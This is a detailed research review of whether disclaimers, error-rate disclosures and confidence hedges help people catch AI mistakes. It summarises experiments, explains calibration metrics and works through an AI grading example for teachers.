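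The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the 60 images, the researchers switched off the AI and everyone classified 25 more. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the kind of image it had got wrong, as if they had picked up its bias. People who had seen the warning misclassified 15%, and those who had never had AI advice misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, since only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The second experiment showed a similar gap, with error rates of about 14% for the warned group and 28% for the unwarned group.

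### Why warnings might work in one place and not another

The most plausible explanation is that a warning helps when people can check the answer, because it can only give them a reason to look. In Vicente and Matute's task, anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see that the AI was wrong. In the medical cases, a student who looked again would still find evidence for both diagnoses.

The first of Vicente and Matute's experiments offers some evidence that the warning worked by making people check the image. Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They knew that it made mistakes but still followed 29% of its wrong advice, because they lacked the habit of comparing its verdict with the image. Vasconcelos (2022) found, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*,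 that people overrelied less the more plainly an explanation exposed the AI's mistake, which provides some indirect support.

But checkability can't be the only factor. Peters and Scharlau asked people to sort images of geometric shapes with advice from an AI that the researchers made worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research programme they belong to, urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and colleagues in which people kept following an AI's wrong recommendations after learning about its limitations and being told they could contradict it.

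The two experiments also presented the warning differently. Vicente and Matute put it on a separate screen before the task. The medical students saw it beside the feedback, in the standard wording that ChatGPT users know and may have stopped reading long ago. The students also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI's verdict and the image together. Any of these differences could matter, but neither experiment varied them one at a time.

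"20% wrong" and "80% correct" contain the same information, yet people often react differently to them. Vicente and Matute cite a 1980s experiment in which people thought better of a medical treatment with a "50% success rate" than of one with a "50% failure rate". In their own experiment, students who read "20% wrong" followed 13% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for students who read "80% correct". This difference was not statistically significant, though Vicente and Matute treat it as an argument for stating errors. The only clear difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

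Earlier findings on this kind of framing also conflict. Lacson and colleagues found that framing changed how people used a diagnostic aid. Kim and Song found that people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations when they knew its performance, but giving that performance as a 20% error rate or as 80% accuracy made no difference. Stating the error rate is still sensible, because it takes no extra effort and has worked at least as well as stating the accuracy.

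### A disclaimer on every answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) put a disclaimer at the end of every answer. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the AI might not know the full context. The three interventions they tested generally failed to improve people's judgement, but the disclaimer did help on one of the two tasks.

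That task used difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they resisted it 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without. When the advice was right, they took it 71% of the time with the disclaimer and 66% without. The disclaimer was the only intervention that improved both figures, and did not noticeably slow people down. It also made their confidence match the AI's accuracy better, as people who followed the AI gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

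The result is fragile, though. Neither improvement was statistically significant alone, although a ratio combining them was. The task also used only two questions, so the finding could depend on those particular questions or on the AI's wrong arguments about them.

In the other task, people used photographs to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The disclaimer did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. On the strictest measure, which counted people as following advice only if they adopted the AI's number almost completely, those who saw the disclaimer resisted bad advice more often (79% against 68%). They also seemed to follow good advice less often (39% against 47%), though that difference could be due to chance. This fits the idea that warnings help only when people can check the advice, since they can work through a logic question but can't count the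 beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

### Saying how good the AI is

A warning can also contain a figure for the AI's accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of such a figure when the AI is much less accurate than people think. Their participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was genuine, participants saw the guess of an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and could switch to it. Only some participants learned the AI's accuracy.

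| The AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy undisclosed | Switched to its guess, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy relied on it about as much however bad it was. On average they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Disclosing its accuracy therefore changed people's behaviour when the AI was worse than they expected, but not when it matched their expectations. A general warning might likewise do most for people who think too highly of the AI, and little for people who are already sceptical, such as Kıyak and colleagues' medical students.

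Participants who knew that the worst AI was right only a fifth of the time still switched to its answer on 14% of the transcripts. They had no good reason to switch, because picking a contestant at random would be right a third of the time.

The benefit to their accuracy is less certain than the change in their behaviour. With the worst AI, final accuracy was about the same whether people knew its quality or not (25% and 26%). Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that disclosure helped because people who weren't told the AI's quality ended up five points below their own first guesses, while people who were told lost nothing. But the uninformed group had, by chance, started with somewhat better guesses, which gave them more to lose. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the middling AI, where people who knew its quality were right 44% of the time, compared with 38% for those who didn't.

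### Saying where the AI fails

An average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong on 17% of images overall but on every image of one kind. A user who knew only the average would have underestimated the risk on those images and overestimated it on the rest.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried telling people about an AI's specific weaknesses. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some had an AI they believed to be 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with notes on its weaknesses. Each person saw 30 items. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of them, 40% accurate on a group of five and 20% accurate on another group of five. The notes appeared only on the items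 in the two less accurate groups, and either gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item or named two classes it often confused.

The detailed results are less consistent than Blanchard and colleagues' summary, which reports better error detection and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks. On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone, but they did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without notes. On the satellite images, which people could label with about 90% accuracy unaided, neither the AI nor the notes helped.

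The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People did worse on these birds with the AI than without it, and the notes brought their accuracy back up. On the hotel reviews, the notes did not help people with the items they appeared on. This is odd because each review was either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right only 20% of the time, a person can be right 80% of the time by always giving the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. A useful note may need to say what to do.

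Much of the benefit came from items without notes, where people tended to follow the AI more often. This helped in the experiment because the AI was almost always right on those items. If the developers had overlooked a serious weakness, following the AI more often would be a mistake, just as flags can do harm when they miss too many errors.

### Can a warning make people less careful?

A warning could backfire if people get so used to it that they stop noticing it, or if they take it as a sign that the AI is honest and become less careful. Both effects would be hard to detect in a short experiment, especially the first.

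Bo and colleagues expect their disclaimer to wear off for the same reason that people ignore alarms that are repeatedly false. Their participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, which was too short to test this over longer use. The problem would grow as AI improves. If an AI is right 95% of the time and puts a warning on every answer, the warning is unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and people who learn to skip it are right that it usually doesn't apply. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the disclaimer within the conversation or showing it only where errors are especially common, but they tested neither idea.

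Vicente and Matute's sessions were only slightly longer, and their results were mixed. In the first experiment, students who had read "20% wrong" stayed equally careful throughout the 60 images, while uninformed students followed more and more wrong advice. In the third, people followed more wrong advice in the second half whether or not they had read the warning. Notes on specific weaknesses may stay effective for longer. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who saw such notes became more accurate over the 30 items in the two tasks where the notes seemed to help, perhaps because they were learning how to use them.

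Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that both kinds of backfiring occur, but the evidence is weak. The study surveyed 52 people, who rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Moving the disclaimer or making it bolder had no statistically significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. The argument for habituation is based on an average influence rating of 3.11 out of 5 for a banner above the AI passages, compared with 3.12 where there was no disclaimer. Since people gave a middling rating to the influence of a disclaimer that didn't exist, it is hard to know what the ratings measure. The argument that disclaimers seem honest is based on open-ended comments, such as one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI appeared to know its limits. Some people evidently react this way, as the interviews about the tool with checking functions also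 suggested. But the survey recorded only opinions, so it can't show that anyone checked less.

If warnings immediately made people complacent, those who saw one should have followed more wrong advice than those who didn't. None of Vicente and Matute's experiments found this, and neither did Bo and colleagues. People who saw warnings tended to perform worse in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, which is a reason for caution, but this could equally be because they rejected good advice. The short-term evidence suggests that warnings are more likely to have no effect than to do harm.

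### What research on conflicts of interest adds

The classic evidence that an admission can backfire comes from human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was higher, and in some cases they had to disclose this. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers inflated their figures much more once they had disclosed their interest, and the people they advised expected some bias but badly underestimated it. Overall, disclosure harmed the people it was meant to protect.

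Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated after disclosing a conflict of interest. Disclosure made them feel morally entitled to push their own interests, and it gave them a strategic reason to inflate their advice, since they could expect listeners to discount it. Neither reason applies directly to a fixed warning under a chatbot's answers, because the warning doesn't affect what the model writes. The nearest equivalent would be a company that puts less work into accuracy because it has already warned its users. That is a real possibility, but these experiments don't test it.

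The finding about people who receive the advice would carry over most easily to AI, but it is also the least secure. FORRT's replication record, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, lists a 2019 study by Sah that repeated a later experiment by the same team. Like that experiment, Sah's study found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients less accurate or changed how much they discounted the advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure works. They argue that it works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

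In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to serve the adviser's interests. A patient may not want to insult her doctor by refusing a treatment after the doctor has admitted to profiting from it. People probably feel less of this pressure with software, although an employee might feel it with the manager who bought it.

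In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore points out that people struggle to work out what a conflict-of-interest disclosure means. They can guess that a doctor's outside interests have some influence, but not how much. Readers of the warning "AI can make mistakes" face the same problem.

### Whether to use a warning, and how to word it

A general warning is worth including where people have the means and time to check the AI's answers. It takes almost no effort to add, it may prevent a modest share of errors, and there is little evidence that it makes people accept more wrong answers in the short run. It is also honest towards new users, who may expect more of the AI than it can deliver.

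The case against relying on a general warning is much stronger than the case against including one. The same text worked in one experiment and barely worked in the next, and no participant saw it daily for months. Even more thorough preparation doesn't fully protect people from AI errors. In a trial that NEJM Clinician describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course could consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases, and those whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that it was useless, but the result makes it hard to believe that a one-sentence warning would be enough.

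A warning also does little to protect the organisation that displays it. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They interpret this case, and the sanctions on lawyers who filed invented citations, as showing that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, and that disclosing that it might be wrong is not enough.

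An organisation that uses a warning should make it as informative as its testing allows. For the school's grading tool, that might be: "This grader gets about one mark in five wrong. It is often too harsh on correct answers that use an unusual method. Compare the mark with the pupil's work before you accept it." Unlike "AI can make mistakes", this version gives the teacher an error rate rather than a success rate, a known weakness and a specific check to make. The evidence for each of these choices is limited.

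The general part of the message should appear on its own screen before marking begins, as in Vicente and Matute's experiments, and the sentence about unusual methods should appear again beside the answers it applies to. The error rate must come from the school's own kind of exercises and be updated whenever the grader changes. If the school has no such figure, it should leave the number out, because a teacher who reads "one in five" when the true rate is one in two will be less careful than she should be.

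## Saying how sure the AI is of a particular answer

An AI grader that puts "60% sure" beside one mark and "95% sure" beside the next gives the teacher a reason to check the first mark before the second. The strength of that reason depends on where the figures come from and what she can do about them. Expressions of doubt made people more accurate in some experiments, but in others they led people to reject more answers without getting better at identifying the wrong ones.

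### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and give each answer a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the model generates the figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the figure may partly reflect how the question was phrased.

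Models can also express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", though by default they do so rarely and unreliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the hedges models do use often don't match their underlying certainty. Training may be part of the cause, since a model that human raters mark down for sounding unsure will learn to sound sure.

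Developers with access to the model's internals can look at its token probabilities instead. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. If the "5" in the grader's mark had a probability of 0.9, that could serve as the grader's confidence in the mark. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared this method with asking the model how sure it was, using a puzzle in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to pick the piece that a person described. Its token probabilities averaged 97% for the pieces it chose, but only 53% of those pieces were right. When the researchers separately asked it to divide its confidence among all the available pieces, it gave its choices an average of 55%.

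The last method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model can word one answer in many ways, so researchers group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, called *semantic entropy*. It needs no access to the model's internals, but every extra answer takes time and money. It also can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, as when a grader always misreads the same unusual method.

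### Calibration, with an example

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

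Suppose the AI grader gives 100 marks:

| Stated confidence | Marks | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.07. The grader is somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 69%.

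A low ECE doesn't make the figures useful, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the grader wrote "69% sure" beside every mark, its ECE would improve from 0.07 to 0, but the figures would no longer give the teacher any guidance.

Two other measures detect this problem. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The grader in the table scores 0.198, and the one that always writes "69%" scores 0.214. The *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for figures that carry no information and 1 for figures that separate right from wrong completely. The grader scores 0.67. The AUROC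 matters most for someone who has to find errors, because they can easily correct for consistent exaggeration but not for a poor ranking.

In the puzzle experiment, asking GPT-4.1 how sure it was of its answers gave a much lower calibration error (ECE) than reading its token probabilities (0.15 against 0.44). The stated confidence was lower, but it was hardly better for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for both methods.

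### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

Calibration varies widely between models and between tasks. ConfidenceBench gave 15 models 200 questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

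Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. In the version of the test that buried the relevant evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 22 of those were wrong. Four of the other five answers were also wrong. A reviewer who checked only those five would have caught four errors and missed 22.

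Models tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2025, and found that their average confidence was 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were underconfident on easy question sets. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34% confident on average but had about a 10% chance of being right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model put its average chance of success at 62% and solved nine of them, or 10%. This pattern is a problem for oversight because people are also least able to spot mistakes on hard questions.

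Calibration has improved. When Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, came out in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard now lists errors of 20 to 57 points for nine of the ten most accurate models and gives no figure for the other.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often models give a wrong answer when they don't give a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67 after subtracting wrong answers. This implies that it got about 12% of questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. But a model can get a low rate by refusing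 most questions, and a small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how people respond to doubt expressed in words. In it, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw a fictional AI search engine's answer to each question. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and four were right and four were wrong. Everyone could use the web or any other source.

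Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half the answers, written in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The last group had no AI. The hedges were placed at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

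People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and were significantly more accurate (72.8% vs. 63.9%). People who saw impersonal hedges agreed 77.6% of the time and were 67.9% accurate, and neither figure differed significantly from the group without hedges. The two hedged groups also didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results aren't firm evidence that first-person wording works better.

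An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People were accurate when they agreed with the right answers or disagreed with the wrong ones.

| | AI right: agreed, and so accurate | AI wrong: agreed | AI wrong: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, other answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 43.6% |
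| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 64.7% |

(People without the AI never saw its answers, so for them "agreed" means only that they came to the same conclusion.)

The first-person hedges seem to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject them. On hedged answers, the catch rate rose from 33% to 52% while the false challenge rate stayed at about 11%, so d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.3. Because the hedges were random, they contained no information about which answers were wrong, and the extra accuracy must have come from what people did after seeing them. In the first-person group, 34% of people said they had done their own web search on hedged answers, compared with 23% on the other answers.

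The first-person group also caught more of the errors in unhedged answers, so first-person hedges may have made people more careful in general. In the impersonal group, the effect was more limited to the hedged answers. People agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a bigger difference than in the first-person group.

People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and were quicker. But this AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 77% without the AI, 83% with it, and 85% with a first-person hedge on every answer.

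### When hedging changes decisions without improving them

Later work has been less encouraging. Poelitz and colleagues review several earlier studies of confidence displays, including one by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 in which informative confidence figures did not improve people's decisions. People rightly accepted more of the AI's recommendations when its confidence was high than when it was low. But the cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so those who rejected its answer had no better answer of their own.

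In the medical experiment, accuracy was nine points higher in the first-person group than in the group without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues also describe this experiment, but they mistakenly say that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

Their own experiment tests hedges under different conditions. A person can see a target pattern and describes the pieces needed to build it, and an AI picks each piece from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen, and the AI often repeats the person's vague description. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right.

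| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| The message and an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

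The d′ figures here are rough, since they come from group averages and count every response except acceptance as a challenge.

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system can place its hedges this way, because it would have to know the right answer. So the researchers also tried hedging whenever the AI's stated belief was spread widely over the pieces, with the threshold set so that the AI would hedge about as often as it was wrong. People then accepted far fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones. They were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges. They also did worse than people who saw the description with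 no hedges, though that difference could be due to chance.

The hedges failed because they did little to distinguish wrong moves from right ones. On the moves that people saw, GPT-4.1's stated belief had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Another test suggests why. Vaguer instructions raised both errors and stated uncertainty, but adding look-alike pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty barely changed. The AI tended to switch to a look-alike with almost as much confidence as it had in the right piece. Newer models showed the same weakness, but the result doesn't show that hedges would fail on tasks where a model's confidence is more informative.

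### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A model may have useful information about its own reliability that its users don't receive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared three language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the models' internal figures held information that their ordinary explanations didn't convey.

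When the researchers selected explanations whose expressed certainty matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models. However, they selected from answers that people had already rated, so nobody used a system that worked this way. Another limitation is that they measured how confident people felt, and a person can rightly doubt a wrong answer without knowing the right one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty about a whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, which is another reason not to treat confidence as the goal.

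### Two conditions for a hedge to help

Most of these seemingly contradictory results fit a simple explanation in which a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and the reader has another way to find the answer.

The study by Zhang and colleagues met only the first condition, because people knew which answers were doubtful but couldn't improve on them. The medical experiment, where the doubt was random, met only the second, but it still worked. Random doubt can help when the AI is wrong half the time and a web search often settles the matter, because almost any extra checking is useful. It acts like a repeated general warning, and it too becomes less useful as the AI improves. In the puzzle, hedges based on the AI's own belief nearly failed both conditions, because they hardly tracked error and people had only a written description to compare with the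 instruction.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a November 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, measured how often people checked a chatbot's answers before deciding whether to accept them. Six people received trivia answers, each with a link to a source. Some answers began "I'm not sure", and half of the sources had nothing to do with the answer. People opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one.

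The increase in checking is plausible and agrees with what people reported in the medical experiment, but six participants are too few to establish its size. The figures are also odd. They imply that when people didn't open the sources, they adopted nearly all the answers with irrelevant sources but only about 62% of those with relevant ones, although they had no way of knowing which were which. Sohn and colleagues didn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that people caught more errors.

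Giving the overseer something to check alongside the doubt has practical value. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete. In the puzzle, an exact description of the chosen piece, with no hedge, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. When an AI says precisely what it has done, the overseer can compare that with what she wanted.

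### The confident wrong answer

Once people learn that hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, they will reasonably trust unhedged answers more. One participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

There is little evidence on how much harm this does. In the puzzle, when hedges came from the AI's own belief, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves it failed to hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when there were no hedges. That difference could easily be chance. With the well-placed hedges, acceptance of such moves fell from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, people in the impersonal group caught 32.8% of the unhedged errors, almost exactly the same share as people who never saw a hedge. But participants answered only eight questions, and the hedges were random, so there was no pattern to learn. We can't infer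 much from either experiment about a teacher who has used the same grader for a year.

Suppose a teacher uses an AI grader that gets 20 of every 100 marks wrong. On familiar exercises, it hedges on 12 of the wrong marks and 8 of the right ones. If she checks all 20 hedged marks and a random quarter of the other 80, she makes 40 checks and finds about 14 of the 20 errors. She would find only about 8 by checking 40 marks at random, so relying on the hedges is a good habit for these exercises.

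Then the school starts using the grader for a new subject. It still gets 20 marks in 100 wrong, but now it hedges on only 3 of those 20 and on 1 of the 80 it gets right. That is the same share of errors that GPT-5.6 Sol gave less than 90% confidence. The teacher keeps to her routine, so she makes 28 checks instead of 40 and finds about 7 errors, half as many as before and slightly fewer than random checking used to find. Nothing looks wrong to her, and the drop in hedges seems like good news.

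Flags can do this kind of harm when they miss too many errors, but here the same flags used to help. People adjust to an AI's record if they can see it. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of the AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. The teacher can make that adjustment only if someone tells her about the errors she missed. Whoever runs the grader should therefore check a random sample of its confident marks, particularly after a change of subject or model, and tell the teachers what they find.

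### Choosing the words

First-person wording has slightly better support in English, since "I'm not sure, but" significantly improved accuracy and "It's not clear, but" did not. How people interpreted the phrases may explain the difference. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people were more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting sources. A few people across the two groups thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human, which gives them no reason to check the answer.

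First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their intention to rely on it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that judges its wording by user satisfaction would probably choose the impersonal version, or no hedge at all, and its users would catch fewer errors. (Kim and colleagues worked at Microsoft or did the research during an internship there, and they recommend that companies test the wording on users before release.)

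Numbers are more precise than words like "probably", which people interpret differently. But people often misread probabilities, and a number can suggest a precision that the model doesn't have. If answers that a model rates as 98% certain have a measured accuracy of 82%, the designer should show users 82% instead.

For the grader, a reasonable hedge might be: "I'm not sure about this mark. I gave no points for the method because it doesn't match the mark scheme. About four in ten marks like this are wrong, so please compare the method with the scheme." This combines first-person doubt, a measured error rate, what the grader did and where the teacher can look, but no experiment has tested them together.

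### Choosing the threshold

An AI also needs a threshold for how uncertain it must be before it hedges. A lower threshold flags more wrong answers but also casts doubt on more right ones. In the puzzle, hedging whenever the AI's uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, depending on the model, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

Only better information can improve both figures at once. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that the AUROC of models' confidence usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that withholds doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Hedging does less harm than withholding, because someone can still check the answer, but it has the same trade-off.

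Where to set the threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. Leaving aside right answers that people wrongly reject, a hedge is worth showing when:

chance the answer is wrong × extra chance of catching the error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes the teacher two minutes, an uncaught wrong mark takes the school an hour of handling complaints and corrections, and a hedge raises her chance of catching an error from 30% to 70%. The hedge saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ (0.4 × 60), or about 8%. If the teacher has no way to check the mark, the extra chance of catching an error is close to zero, and the hedge isn't worthwhile however likely an error is. She then needs a second marker, or a grader that declines to give a mark.

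This formula needs the measured chance of an error. The school could have the AI grade a few hundred exercises that already have reliable marks, group the AI's marks by its stated confidence, and show a hedge for every group in which more than 8% are wrong. A model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose most confident group was wrong about 18% of the time, would then hedge on nearly everything. Those hedges would amount to a general warning, so the school would do better to use a general warning instead and look for a model whose confidence varies more.

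The school would have to repeat the exercise whenever the model changes. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An update like that moves the threshold for everyone who uses the model, whether or not they notice.

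## Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

If an AI grader says "I'm not sure about this mark," the teacher knows it may have made a mistake but still has to find out where. Highlighting one element of the exercise can direct her to the mistake, if there really is one there. She also needs to know what it means when the grader doesn't highlight something.

### Words, steps and whole answers

An AI system can attach uncertainty to single words, to steps in its reasoning, or to the answer as a whole. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang built a version of each for *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, which they presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

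Each word's uncertainty score came from the model's token probabilities, combined as a geometric mean when the word had several tokens. If the three tokens of "uncertainty" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's probability would be about 0.71 and its uncertainty about 29%. Less certain words had a darker red background, and readers could move a slider to hide the fainter marks.

For steps, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. Readers saw these in a diagram of linked boxes. For the whole answer, the model gave one percentage, shown as a bar.

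Other systems mark phrases or sentences. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each phrase from patterns inside the model, and some tools use a second model to compare each sentence with source documents. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty leave confident errors unmarked. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can make such errors even when they have the correct knowledge.

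### 192 people and eight medical questions

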